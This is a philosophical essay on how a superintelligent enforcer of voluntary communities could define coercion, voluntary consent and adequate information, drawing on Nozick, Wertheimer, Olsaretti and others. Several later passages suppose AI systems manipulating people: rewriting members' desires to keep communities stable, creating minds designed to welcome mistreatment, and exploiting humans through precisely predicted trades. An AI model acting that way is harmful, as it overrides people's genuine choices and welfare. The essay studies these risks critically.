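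Much weaker systems already have some of this ability. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) examines the software through which people now deal with one another, including social media, search engines and the programs that monitor warehouse workers. These systems can observe the relationships they mediate and intervene in them in real time and on a very large scale. Lazar argues that governing people through them creates new difficulties for justificatory neutrality, which is roughly the idea that an authority should justify what it does without relying on a disputed view of how to live.

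The sheriff can wait for complaints, but an enforcer that sees everything would also need a policy on people who never complain, such as a wife who stopped mentioning the ferry because of how her husband looked at her when she did.

Legal limits could give the enforcer the same excuses a sheriff has. The law might forbid it to observe a home unless a resident invited it in, or to land on an island without a warrant. If the elders then made their threat in the baker's kitchen, the enforcer could truthfully say that it didn't know. But the people who wrote the law would have known that it would leave some threats undetected, and would have accepted this for the sake of privacy. That may be a good tradeoff, and the elders and the baker might both agree to it, since neither wants a machine listening to them at home. In that case the limit would be less contestable than a definition of coercion,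 but it would still involve a judgment about how much hidden coercion to tolerate.

The enforcer could order the baker's children to speak to him, but it could not make them want to without altering their minds. It could, however, give him a house, an oven and customers on another island without using force on anyone or ruling on what the elders did. A rich and capable enforcer could settle many complaints this way, so it would have to choose between definitions less often. The baker would still have lost his children, though, and the elders might complain that the enforcer was bribing their members to leave.

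## Coercion

An enforcer might offer the baker a house on another island, while the elders threaten to cut him off from his children if he leaves. Both are trying to influence his decision by changing its consequences, but most philosophers would treat them differently because they think threats can coerce people and offers usually can't. Much of the modern debate about coercion is about how to tell a threat from an offer.

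In everyday speech, people call many kinds of pressure coercive, including advertising and the wish to please one's parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses a narrower sense that excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. In this sense, the usual way to coerce someone is to get her to do as you say by threatening her with something bad if she refuses.

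A friend who warns the weaver that the ferry leaks is only persuading her, because he has no control over whether it sinks. If a drought kills her crops and hunger drives her off the island, she may have no real choice, but nobody has coerced her. Force is harder to classify. When guards carry her off the ferry, she doesn't give in, because they have left her no decision to make. Until the 1960s, most writers counted both force and threats of force as coercion. Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) dealt only with threats, and most later writers followed him. The philosopher Scott Anderson objects that force and threats often work together. A prison, for example, holds its inmates with both walls and penalties for trying to escape.

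### Threats, offers and the baseline

Suppose the elders want to keep the weaver off the ferry. On the encyclopedia's simplified version of Nozick's analysis, they coerce her if they tell her they will respond to her boarding in a way that makes boarding worse for her than staying, she believes them, and she stays at least partly to avoid that response.

This doesn't yet separate threats from offers. If the elders promise her a new loom for staying, they also make boarding less attractive, because she would lose the loom. Any conditional proposal has one outcome if the other person agrees and another if she refuses. One classifies it by comparing the outcome she likes less with a baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her purse gets hurt, and people who keep their purses normally don't, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a holiday package gets no holiday, which is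 what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the salesman is making an offer. If the elders promise a loom for staying and a beating for leaving, they are threatening her, because the outcome she likes less is the beating.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to demand, and he used an example to show the difference. An owner beats his slave regularly. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. If the baseline is what usually happens, this is an offer, since a slave who refuses gets only his usual beating. If the baseline is what the owner owes the slave, the proposal is a threat, since the owner shouldn't be beating him at all.

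Nozick proposed using the baseline the recipient prefers whenever the two conflict. The slave would prefer the one on which he isn't beaten. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines conflict, and proposed always using the baseline the recipient prefers. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills seems to be coercing them.

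A baseline of what usually happens also works poorly for ordinary commerce. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

An enforcer can't settle whether a proposal is coercive just by predicting what will happen, even though prediction seems to require no opinion about rights and a superintelligence would be very good at it. What usually happens on an island depends partly on what the enforcer allows. If it tolerates the owner's beatings, they remain normal, his proposal counts as an offer, and the enforcer finds no coercion. If it prevents beatings, they stop being normal, and the same proposal counts as a threat. Each policy would make its own verdict correct, so the enforcer can't use the prediction to choose between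 them.

### Rights or power

A definition of coercion is moralised if applying it requires first deciding who has a right to do what. Alan Wertheimer gave the best-known moralised account in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his test, the elders coerce the weaver if they threaten to make her worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and the threat leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. He thinks that deciding whether she has a reasonable choice also requires a moral judgment. A man threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet the same threat may still leave him a reasonable choice if the demand is to commit a murder.

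The account handles the slave, the merchant and the electricity company well. It also explains why coercion is worth stopping, since whoever coerces someone is threatening to wrong them.

The best objection to Wertheimer's test is that it makes justified coercion hard to describe. Most people would say that a state rightly coerces burglars when it threatens them with prison. But if burglars deserve prison, the state isn't threatening to make them worse off than they ought to be, so on Wertheimer's test it doesn't coerce them. This would be more dangerous in an enforcer that nobody can resist than in a criminal court, because the enforcer could threaten to burn every city that broke its rules and sincerely report that it had never coerced anyone. Citizens who disagreed would have to dispute its whole view of their rights before they could call the threat coercive.

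A non-moralised account avoids this by identifying coercion from what people do to one another, whether or not they were entitled to do it. Anderson, in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, connects coercion with the power to enforce one's decisions on others by using force, violence or threats of them to constrain, disable or harm someone. Bystanders who see police dragging a man out of a building can tell that the police are coercing him without knowing whether he is a burglar or the owner.

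This account may leave out too much. John Stuart Mill thought that public opinion could be as effective as law, and that men "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread". Elders who control every job on an island may never need to use force. Joel Feinberg's non-moralised account can count them as coercive, because it measures how much pressure a proposal puts on a person's will. But it then seems to count an extremely tempting offer as coercive too. It would also mean that someone terrified of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat.

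A non-moralised definition also gives the enforcer less guidance. If coercion includes arresting burglars, an enforcer can't forbid all coercion, so it needs a list of the permitted kinds. Kant, for example, argued that coercion hinders freedom but that the state may use it to stop somebody from hindering another person's freedom. To write the list, the enforcer would have to make much the same judgments about rights that Wertheimer puts into the definition. But one clear advantage of the non-moralised definition is that an enforcer using it would have to admit when it was coercing people and give a reason.

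### The member who signed for ten years

Suppose a nurse signs a contract to stay in a commune for ten years, and nobody deceives or rushes her. After four years she finds another community she likes better, but guards at the dock stop her from leaving.

Nozick suggests that people who join an association may make commitments about when they can leave. Bader points out that Nozick's book then gives two answers about the nurse. Parts I and II rest on a theory of individual rights and use a moralised notion of coercion. On this account, because she signed the contract, the commune may keep her there by force until it ends, and this doesn't count as coercion.

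Part III, the argument about utopia, is meant to hold without that theory, and it requires that members stay because they prefer their community. The nurse no longer prefers hers, so the guards are coercing her, regardless of what she signed. Bader concludes that this argument gives members an unrestricted right to leave. Under Parts I and II, the nurse may not break her contract and go, but under Part III the framework can achieve utopia only if she is free to do so.

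On the Part III view, the ban on leaving did no harm while she was happy. It became coercion when she changed her mind, even if the guards and the contract stayed the same. An enforcer that followed Part III would therefore have to know what she wants now, while one that followed Parts I and II would have to read her contract.

Both answers have some merit. The commune may have built a clinic because she promised to stay, and many joint projects are possible only if people can hold one another to their promises. But the freedom to leave was supposed to make the framework acceptable to people who disagree about nearly everything else, and many of them will change their minds.

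Bader also considers an association that would collapse if one member left. If the nurse's departure closed the commune, forty people might lose the home they liked best so that one person could have hers. An enforcer that wanted as many people as possible to live where they would choose might make her stay. Bader replies that such reasoning requires weighing one person's preferences against another's, which can't be done without the moral considerations Part III was meant to avoid.

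The enforcer could let her leave and make her pay compensation, as Kukathas would with the man who sold himself into slavery. This would satisfy most people if the sum were modest. But if she couldn't pay and the guards held her until she did, the same dispute would start again. An enforcer told only to uphold Nozick's framework and prevent coercion would have reason both to hand her back to the guards and to put her on the ferry.

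### Shunning, hell and the only employer

The baker's neighbours and children normally talk to him. If the baseline is what usually happens, the elders are threatening him when they say this will end if he leaves. If the baseline is what people owe him, the answer depends on who would stop talking to him. His neighbours probably don't owe him their company, so they may withdraw it. But a father and his young children may well have a claim to see each other, and elders who forbid it would be threatening to violate that claim.

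Rights may not settle even the neighbours' case, because it is sometimes wrong to threaten something one is entitled to do. A blackmailer may be free to publish a secret but not to demand money for keeping it. Mitchell Berman ties the wrongness of a threat to the wrongness of carrying it out, which makes blackmail difficult to explain. Stephen White suggests that the blackmailer wrongs his victim by making the victim responsible for preventing something that should not be the victim's responsibility. On White's view, the neighbours might be free to shun the baker but not to threaten to shun him to make him stay. If an enforcer adopted this rule, communities might start shunning people without warning, which could be worse for the baker than a threat he had time to consider.

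A preacher who tells a young woman that she will burn in hell if she leaves her community is giving a warning on Nozick's analysis, because he doesn't claim that he will burn her. If he says that he will curse her himself, and she believes he can, his statement meets Nozick's conditions for a threat. Yet she may be equally afraid in both cases, and an unbeliever might not be afraid in either.

The enforcer might want to protect her from false warnings of hell while allowing true ones. It would then have to decide whether hell exists and who goes there, and few decisions would divide the communities more. It could instead check whether the preacher is sincere, which a superintelligence might be able to do, but sincere preachers can be the most frightening. If the objection is to deceit, the problem is with her consent rather than with coercion.

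Suppose a community owns the cannery, the only employer on its island, and tells the workers that it will dismiss anyone who stops going to chapel. A good worker normally keeps her job, so by that baseline this is a threat. It is much less clear whether the community owes her the job regardless of her faith. Most people would let a church dismiss a priest who stopped believing in God, but fewer would let it dismiss a cannery worker for the same reason. The answer may also depend on how the community became the only employer.

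David Zimmerman's best-known example is also set on an island. A destitute woman there accepts work for a pittance, and because this is better than nothing, the proposal looks like an offer. But if the employer has kept her poor by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because without the employer's interference she could have found something better on the mainland. The encyclopedia replies that any coercion lies in the ban on boats rather than in the job offer. That view would suit an enforcer, since it could lift the ban without deciding what a fair wage is.

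Joan McGregor thinks an imbalance of power can be enough for coercion even if the stronger party did nothing to create it. On her account, an employer coerces a worker if the worker depends on him, he can influence whether something seriously bad happens to her, and he takes advantage of this. The cannery might therefore coerce its workers even if it became the only employer because nobody else wanted to open a business there. Allowing the boats to sail would help only workers who could find a job elsewhere.

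### Exclusion without a coercer

*Thinking About Groups* (Holbo, 2017), a post on the blog Crooked Timber about a book by the political theorist Jacob Levy, describes a case in which responsibility is much harder to assign than at the cannery, which has a manager to complain to. Holbo imagines Jim Crow, the racial segregation once enforced by law in the American South, without any help from the state. All the white families in a town form an association and agree to shun the one black family, so nobody will hire them, sell to them or be in the same room with them. The association also shuns any white person who refuses to take part.

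Holbo uses the case to argue against the principle that whatever one person may do, many people may do together. One shopkeeper who turns the family away might be exercising his freedom of association. But when every shopkeeper does the same, the family may be unable to live in the town and may in practice be unable to escape the group's power.

On Nozick's analysis, the association doesn't coerce the black family, because it demands nothing of them and they will be excluded whatever they do. But it requires any white grocer who would like to sell to them to refuse or lose his friends. An enforcer that followed the analysis might reach the strange conclusion that the grocer was the victim.

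The enforcer could break up the association, but the other families might still refuse to deal with the excluded family out of private prejudice. There would then be no agreement to ban, and no one person's refusal would be decisive. The enforcer would have to order particular people to trade with the family, support it directly, or accept its exclusion.

Holbo suggests stricter rules for larger and more powerful groups, by analogy with laws against monopolies. A club with six members could exclude whomever it liked, but all the grocers in a town together could not. He admits that this is much less clear than a simple right to associate, and that it borrows from the rival view that groups should follow liberal principles internally. He also thinks applying that view everywhere would deprive people of convents and girls' schools.

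In a framework of many communities, the answer would depend on the available alternatives as well as on size. An island that admits only Catholics does little harm to a Protestant family if twenty other islands would welcome them. If every other island also refuses them, each for its own lawful reasons, they have to stay where they are, even though nobody is stopping them from leaving. A superintelligence could tell exactly how many islands would accept them, but somebody would have to decide whether one miserable alternative was enough and, if it wasn't, which island had to admit them.

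### How people use the word "forced"

An enforcer might try to avoid these theories by asking ordinary people which members were forced to stay. Experiments suggest that their answers would depend partly on their moral views.

In one of three small studies in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (Phillips and Knobe, 2009), 52 visitors to a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, read about a captain whose ship would sink in a storm unless he made it lighter. Half read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and half read that he threw his wife overboard. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that he "was forced" to do it. The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, though the storm was just as dangerous in both versions.

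These two actions differ in more than morality, since losing a wife is a much greater loss than losing cargo. Phillips and Knobe's hospital study has less of this problem. A chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require the doctor to obey. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her to recover, but knows the drug will cure her. In the other he likes her and wants her to recover, but knows it will kill her. He prescribes it against his own wishes both times. The 56 participants gave "forced" an average rating of 4.9 when the drug cured her and 2.9 when it killed her. When Phillips and Knobe asked another 60 people whether he "did not really have the option" of refusing, the averages were 5.5 and 2.9.

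Phillips and Knobe suggest that people say someone was forced when his other options seem unavailable, and that an option seems more available when it is morally right. Refusing to kill a patient is right, so people think the doctor could have refused. Another explanation is that people often say "he was forced to" to excuse someone, and participants didn't want to excuse the doctor.

Young and Phillips (2011) also found this effect in *The paradox of moral focus*, after recruiting 120 people online and excluding 11. This time the captain ordered a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. Participants were less willing to say that the sailor was forced when the victims were passengers, but no less willing to say that the captain forced him. This is odd, because the second statement implies the first.

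For a larger study in *Sticky situations*, Mandelkern and Phillips (2018) registered their predictions before collecting data from 812 people, who rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. When the first statement they saw was that the sailor was forced by the captain, agreement averaged 76 for cargo and 44 for passengers. When they had already considered whether the captain forced the sailor, agreement with the same statement averaged 63 for cargo and 61 for passengers.

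Young and Phillips treated the mismatch as a logical inconsistency produced by moral blame. Mandelkern and Phillips think people may be consistent. In their view, when a question draws attention to the captain, people take his order into account and are more likely to conclude that the sailor couldn't have done otherwise. This explanation fits the results for the passengers but not for the cargo, where agreement fell when the captain was mentioned first, and Mandelkern and Phillips admit that they have no good explanation for that. Phillips worked on all three papers, which use similar stories, so the evidence would be stronger if it also came from other groups and other kinds of cases.

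If the effect extends to communities, a complaint form that asks "Were you forced to stay?" might get different answers about the same threat than one that asks "Did the elders force you to stay?" Observers' views about leaving could also affect their verdicts. If Phillips and Knobe are right, someone who thinks it would be good for the weaver to leave may see leaving as an open option and conclude that she wasn't forced to stay, while someone who thinks leaving is sinful may be readier to say that she had no choice. None of the experiments tested this. But an AI that learned the meaning of "forced" from human verdicts could also learn the views about leaving that shaped those verdicts.

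### Before the enforcer can use the word

The enforcer needs a baseline whichever account it adopts. The cases above show that a moral baseline would have to be detailed enough to cover what parents, neighbours, employers and congregations owe to people who want to leave. Even if everyone agreed on those obligations, several decisions would remain.

One disputed question is whether a threat has to succeed to count as coercion. On Nozick's analysis, if the weaver boards the ferry despite the threat of a beating, the elders have only tried to coerce her. Most later writers agree. But an enforcer that stopped only successful coercion would protect people who gave in to a threat and not those who defied it, even though the difference might be only their mood that day. It would do better to act on attempts too, but it would then have to decide which threats are too trivial to act on.

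The enforcer also has to decide whose fear determines whether a threat is coercive. A threat that an ordinary person would ignore may terrify someone who grew up in a strict household. A superintelligence might be able to measure each person's fear and protect her accordingly. The elders would then struggle to know what they could lawfully say to her, and the most fearful members would restrict everyone else's speech the most. If the enforcer instead uses an ordinary person as its standard, it has to choose whether that person comes from the weaver's island or somewhere more relaxed.

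A single definition of coercion may not cover everything the enforcer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the choice between them depended on what was at issue. The enforcer could follow him by treating a threat of shunning as coercive enough to release the baker from a contract he signed because of it, but not coercive enough to justify sending in soldiers. This would make many decisions less drastic. The enforcer would also have to decide separately how much pressure cancels a promise, how much justifies a fine and how much justifies force.

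## Voluntary consent

A person can be free of coercion without having consented. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping stranger hasn't threatened him, so on most accounts hasn't coerced him, but the stranger never agreed to the operation. Consent is something a person gives, and it permits others to do what would otherwise wrong him. An enforcer that had stopped every threat on an island would still need to know which members had consented to live by the island's rules.

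Deceit can also produce agreement without coercion. A recruiter might persuade a widow to sign up for five years by telling her that his island has an excellent school, when it has none. Most philosophical theories imply that a lie this important cancels her consent, but ordinary people may disagree. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), gave laypeople more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts, and found that most of them thought a deceived person could still consent. An enforcer that learned the word "consent" from ordinary speakers rather than from philosophers might therefore conclude that the widow consented. Those speakers might still want to release her from the contract, because they could think both that she consented and that it would be unfair to hold her to it.

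### Whose choices narrowed hers

Someone may know all the facts and face no threats, yet agree to something only because her other options are worse. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that whether she acts voluntarily depends on what limits her options. If nature limits them, she acts voluntarily, just as a person can walk somewhere voluntarily even if he would rather fly there unaided. If other people limit them, whether she acts voluntarily depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

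Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The two most desirable people marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the last pair, Z and Z'. Each of them would have preferred any of the other twenty-five partners, but those are all married, so Z and Z' can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick holds that they marry voluntarily, because everyone who turned them down was entitled to do so. He says the same about a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone whose choices shaped the worker's situation also acted voluntarily and within their rights.

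A similar case might arise in a framework of communities. A flood destroys a potter's island, and she applies to join twelve others. Eleven refuse her. One admits only members of its own church, another has no spare houses, and a third already has two potters. The twelfth accepts anyone who agrees to work twelve hours a day, eat in silence and stay for five years, and she signs its agreement.

Under Nozick's rule, she signed voluntarily as long as the eleven islands were entitled to refuse her. If one of them had broken a promise to admit her, her consent might not count as voluntary. The enforcer would therefore have to examine all eleven refusals, and perhaps the earlier choices that led to them, before ruling on her contract with the twelfth island. A superintelligence could probably trace this history, but it would need a theory of rights to know which choices mattered.

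The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick, objected that if the state had every right to lock up a murderer, the rule seems to imply, wrongly, that nobody is forcing him to stay in his cell.

Dominiak's *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* sets out the charge of circularity that is also part of Cohen's challenge. For a libertarian, property changes hands only if the owner transfers it voluntarily. She does not act voluntarily if somebody forces her, and somebody forces her only by violating her property rights. So judging whether a transfer was voluntary requires knowing who owns what, which in turn depends on which transfers were voluntary.

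A defender of Nozick could escape this circle by starting with the first owners, who didn't get their property from anybody, and checking each later exchange in order. But this makes voluntariness much less useful as a defence of the market. Libertarians want to argue that a free market is fair because everybody in it acts voluntarily. If acting voluntarily only means that nobody has violated one's libertarian rights, they are only saying that the market respects the rights they already believe in. Similarly, the potter's signature can't show that the islands treated her fairly, because the enforcer had to assume that they were entitled to their land and houses before it could count her signature as voluntary.

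### Having no acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that libertarian defences of the unrestrained market rely on a moralised definition of voluntariness, and that Nozick's version contains fatal mistakes. She proposes a test that doesn't depend on who had a right to do what. As Bornschein (2022) describes it in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes that none of her other options is acceptable, and voluntary otherwise.

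In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to a critic, Olsaretti argues that whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, not on the chooser's tastes. An option that would leave someone without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, while one that would leave her without a sea view presumably isn't. But whether she chooses voluntarily also depends on what she believes her options are. If the potter believes that her only alternative is to starve, she signs non-voluntarily even if a twelfth letter, offering her a comfortable place, is unopened at the post office.

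The word "because" also matters. If the potter admires austerity and would have joined the twelfth island even if all the others had welcomed her, she joins voluntarily, although she has no acceptable alternative. Two refugees could therefore sign the same contract, one voluntarily and the other not. To tell them apart, the enforcer would have to know what each would have done if they had had acceptable alternatives. A human judge could only guess, but a superintelligence might be able to predict this reliably.

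If the potter signed because she would otherwise have been homeless, Nozick's rule allows the island to hold her to her five years, but Olsaretti's test does not.

Olsaretti thinks libertarians who accept her test should support market regulation and a safety net that would give everybody acceptable options. Bornschein disagrees. In his view, libertarians need consent to justify interfering with somebody, and people who let her starve aren't interfering with her, however reprehensible they may be, whereas taxing others to feed her does interfere with them. The eleven islands could therefore agree that the potter had no acceptable alternative and still refuse to admit her or pay for her keep.

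Bornschein argues that libertarians would have to change their view of contracts instead. They could no longer enforce agreements that people made for lack of an acceptable alternative, including many between very poor people. He cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who attribute the high interest rates that poor borrowers pay in developing countries partly to a lack of quick, cheap and stable contract enforcement. If nobody can make a borrower repay, few people will lend to her at a reasonable rate. Likewise, if the people of the twelfth island knew that the enforcer would never hold a desperate person to her promise, they might stop accepting desperate people, and the potter would have nowhere to go.

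This is a serious objection to using Olsaretti's test without changing anything else. It would be much weaker if the enforcer first offered every refugee a plain room and regular meals. Anyone who then joined a harsh community would be turning down an acceptable alternative, so the enforcer could hold them to their promise. A superintelligence might be able to provide this cheaply, but somebody would have to decide how comfortable the room had to be and who would pay for it.

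The philosopher Gordon Barnes raised a different problem with the case of two people who meet in a desert. One is lost, and the other knows the way out and offers to let him follow. The lost man has no acceptable alternative, yet nobody has treated him unjustly. Olsaretti replied that a forced exchange might be unjust only if one party intentionally and avoidably contributes to the other's being forced. A guide who lets the lost man follow doesn't contribute to this, but a guide who demands ten years' work at subsistence wages does, because he sets the terms so that the man has to accept them.

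On this version, much depends on why the twelfth island requires five years. If every member has made the same promise since its founding, the potter is joining an austere community on its usual terms. If the island adds the clause only for people with nowhere else to go, it is exploiting her situation. Bornschein doubts that even the greedy guide helps to force the man's choice, since being lost is what leaves the man without alternatives. The disagreement is partly about whether someone who didn't cause an emergency can be responsible for the victim's choice being forced. An enforcer would have to decide this whenever a community admitted refugees on special terms.

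### Contracts to become a slave

The potter's promise ends after five years. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagreed. He added that the system would also let people bind themselves permanently never to do so.

The libertarian principle of self-ownership seems to support him. In *Self Ownership*, Cohen (1986) explains that a person who owns himself has the same moral right to dispose of himself that a slaveholder has, in law, to dispose of a slave. Slaveholders could sell their slaves, so it seems self-owners should be able to sell themselves.

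Kukathas also starts from self-ownership, but he would let a man who had sold himself into slavery refuse to work and pay compensation instead. In a note to *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, he reasons that the ban on aggression prevents anyone from forcing another person to do something, even something that person has contracted to do. The buyer therefore may not make the slave work, and the contract has no force. The same argument applies to a contract to paint a fence, so Kukathas doesn't need to show that slavery is worse than other work.

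Suppose three men sell themselves into slavery. One is rich and likes being told what to do. The others need the money to feed their children, one because a drought ruined his harvest and the other because his neighbours stole his. If a contract binds whoever enters it voluntarily, Nozick's rule and Olsaretti's original test give different results for the man ruined by drought. Kukathas's rule releases all three.

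| May the buyer force him to work? | Rich man | Man ruined by drought | Man ruined by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, unless other people wrongly limited his options | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes, unless he sold himself for lack of an acceptable alternative | Yes | No | No |
| Never, whatever he signed | No | No | No |

Many people would choose the last row. But Kukathas's rule would also disappoint people who want others to hold them to their promises. An alcoholic might join an island without alcohol and ask the guards to keep him there for a year, even if he begs to leave. Three months later, he does beg to leave. The guards may stop him if his earlier request counts, but if his present one counts, they are holding him against his will. A superintelligence might predict that he would be grateful by the end of the year. His predicted gratitude is a good reason to keep him, but it can't be the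 only consideration, since he might also be grateful if the guards let him go.

Nozick recognised that people could use such contracts to contract out of the voluntary framework itself, since it lets them agree to any constraint on themselves. If everybody did so, he wrote, the framework wouldn't operate again until the next generation came of age. An enforcer that upheld every such contract might end up maintaining a world in which hardly any adult could leave their community. If it refused to uphold them, it would be deciding for adults which promises they could make.

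### Making people content

A community could change what unhappy members want instead of holding them to a contract. It would still pass Nozick's test of stability, as Bader observed of brainwashing. He expects that most people would prefer to live in a world where nobody brainwashes them, but the test counts only their preferences about which association to belong to.

Nozick doesn't let people who imagine a world specify what its inhabitants want, but his argument about utopia doesn't similarly restrict how real people acquire their desires. An AI that could rewrite people's desires could therefore make any real community stable. An enforcer told to minimise the number of people who wish to leave their communities could improve the communities or make people easier to please, which might take less effort.

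Bader notes that Nozick's argument uses people's preferences to judge institutions and doesn't evaluate the preferences themselves. Peter Singer complains that Nozick pays too little attention to the historical circumstances in which people choose, so on Bader's reading he is appealing to a standard outside those preferences. The enforcer would need such a standard to object to a community whose members were all perfectly happy after their treatment.

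Nozick's theory of rights forbids people to brainwash others by force, so his rule about voluntariness might count a brainwashed member's choice to stay as involuntary. But he wrote the rule for cases in which people lose options, not cases in which somebody alters their desires. Olsaretti's test, at least as she states it, seems to count the choice as voluntary. The member stays because she loves the community, not because she thinks the alternatives are unacceptable. These verdicts may reverse those in the potter's case, where Olsaretti's test protected the potter and Nozick's rule left her bound by her contract.

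Neither test excludes many choices shaped by gentler influences. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when somebody has it because her options are limited. For example, a girl on an island where women may not own boats might grow up never wanting one. Kukathas observes that people may not long for freedom because their communities raised them without any idea that it was desirable, and remarks that some forms of religious education do this quite well. Under Nozick's rule, the girl stays voluntarily if her teachers acted within their rights. Her staying is also voluntary under Olsaretti's test, since she stays because she likes her life.

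Every upbringing shapes what children want, and few people would say that a violinist's daughter who loves the violin has been wronged. The enforcer could ask whether a woman would keep her preference after learning how she acquired it. The violinist's daughter probably would. But a thoroughly brainwashed woman might also keep hers, because her captors could have taught her to approve of the brainwashing. The enforcer could instead ask what she wanted before they captured her. That would work for her, but the girl on the island had no earlier view of boats. To say that her teachers had distorted her wishes, the enforcer would need a view of what a child would want after a proper upbringing.

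### A mind designed to agree

An AI that can create minds could create someone who never wished to be treated differently. In Thomas Cederborg's objection to Roko's proposal for individual utopias, Bob's Advocate punishes the heretic Steve by creating OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in particular circumstances. OldSteve welcomes his own creation as a duty and then suffers without anybody torturing him. The Advocate could make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time.

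Roko's main defence was to hide Steve's existence from Bob and his Advocate. But he admitted that the Advocate might then invent somebody else with a similar personality, whom he called OldEve, and mistreat her in a way that the ban on torture didn't cover. He compared the problem to that of abused children in Alexander's archipelago, who may not know that they can leave or may feel that leaving would betray their families. Alexander's remedy is to teach every child about the other communities and how to leave, and Roko suggested that OldSteve should have similar lessons and the same chance to opt out. Cederborg answered that OldSteve never lacks information. Because OldSteve understands his situation perfectly and regards it as his duty, the lessons wouldn't help him, and he probably wouldn't take the chance to leave.

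Roko also described a man who fills a volcano lair with women designed to be his companions. They live there willingly, although another life would suit them better. Forbidding him to create them would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. Roko thought brief sadness might be acceptable, but constant misery would not be. He therefore suggested supplementing informed consent with tests of how much of a being's life is miserable. But he conceded that there is no hard boundary between people who unwisely give informed consent to torture and willing submissives.

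A test for misery would probably protect OldSteve, but only by overruling his consent. The enforcer would judge his life too bad for anybody to create, whatever he thought of it. It would then need a standard for how much suffering is too much, and for whether a sense of duty or achievement can make up for it. Some religious communities would answer these questions very differently from a community of pleasure-seekers.

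OldSteve's agreement seems to count for little because the Advocate determined the answer before asking the question. Ordinary people who agree to something usually have wishes and reasons that the other party didn't give them. Nozick's ban on specifying the inhabitants' preferences would rule out OldSteve, but might also rule out every other designed mind, since a designer has to give a mind some wishes. Parents influence their children's wishes too, but they can't search through millions of possible children for one who will welcome mistreatment.

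Cederborg proposes giving each person some influence over which preferences about that person an AI adopts, so that Steve could prevent Bob's Advocate from wanting to punish him. This might protect Steve better than a list of forbidden acts, because a clever AI would have less reason to look for loopholes. It is less clear who would exercise this influence for OldEve before she existed.

### Trading with a superintelligence

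Some writers on AI hope to avoid such questions by extending voluntary trade to advanced AIs. They argue that people wouldn't need to worry about an AI's goals if it could get what it wanted only by making deals that other parties accepted. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything could gain by specialising and trading with them for the rest.

A critic in an online discussion of this idea replied that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which are bad at taking part in society. He expected humans to end up in the orangutans' position. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The critic argued that a trade with a superintelligence needn't be one, even if both sides accept it, because humans make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. Working out which trades are good for humans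 would require turning common-sense judgments of human welfare into a system and improving them, since they are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Doing so would mean solving key parts of the problem of giving an AI the right values, which voluntary trade was supposed to make unnecessary to solve.

People also make mistakes when they trade with one another, and most legal systems hold them to most of their bad bargains. A supporter of voluntary trade could say that its purpose is to let people run their own lives, not to guarantee good outcomes. This is a reasonable answer when a man pays too much for a used car. The dealer knows more about cars than the buyer does, but little about the buyer. But a superintelligence might be able to predict the buyer's response to thousands of possible offers and choose the one that benefits it most among those he would accept.

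The man could have an AI adviser of his own. Advocates of voluntary cooperation imagine assistants that know their owners' goals and negotiate for them while they sleep. Such an assistant would help him avoid tricks and hidden clauses. But it would repeat his mistakes if it merely did what he asked, and to correct them it would need a view of what was good for him.

Trade can also change the people who take part in it. Suppose a farmer sells his land to a superintelligence, one field at a time, for entertainment designed for him alone. Nobody lies to him or threatens him, and he always has plenty to eat. Ten years later, he has no land and no friends, and he says he has never been happier. When he sold the first field, he would have been horrified by this outcome. If the enforcer judges his consent by what he accepted at the time, or by what he says now, it will allow the sales. If it judges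 by what he would have thought at the start, it may have to stop him from selling the last field, over his sincere objections.

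## Adequate information

Nobody lied to the farmer who sold his fields, and he could have asked how the sales were likely to end. Other people live as they do because they have never heard of any other life. An enforcer might count a member's staying as a choice as long as she knows she may leave. It might also require her to know that other communities exist, to have some idea of what they are like, or to be able to judge whether she would be better off there. Each added requirement gives more members a complaint against the people who raised them.

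### Not knowing that one can leave

Baccarini and Perhat contrast Kukathas's contented Fatima with Meliha, an unhappy woman who lives in a closed community where women have no rights except the right to leave. She chooses what to cook and when to clean the house, while her husband and tradition determine everything else. She considers this unjust and finds her community's whole outlook morally outrageous, but she doesn't know that she could live differently.

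Kukathas could reply that nobody is stopping Meliha, and that ignorance wouldn't make Fatima unfree either. In *Crowder's Value Pluralism*, Jones quotes Kukathas as explaining that Fatima "may live a life she has not rejected" and that nobody forces her to live one she cannot accept. Only the second point could apply to Meliha, who rejected her life long ago.

Kukathas would do better to ask who will inform her. Somebody would need the authority to enter every village and find out what its women know, and he would probably think that authority more dangerous than the ignorance it removed.

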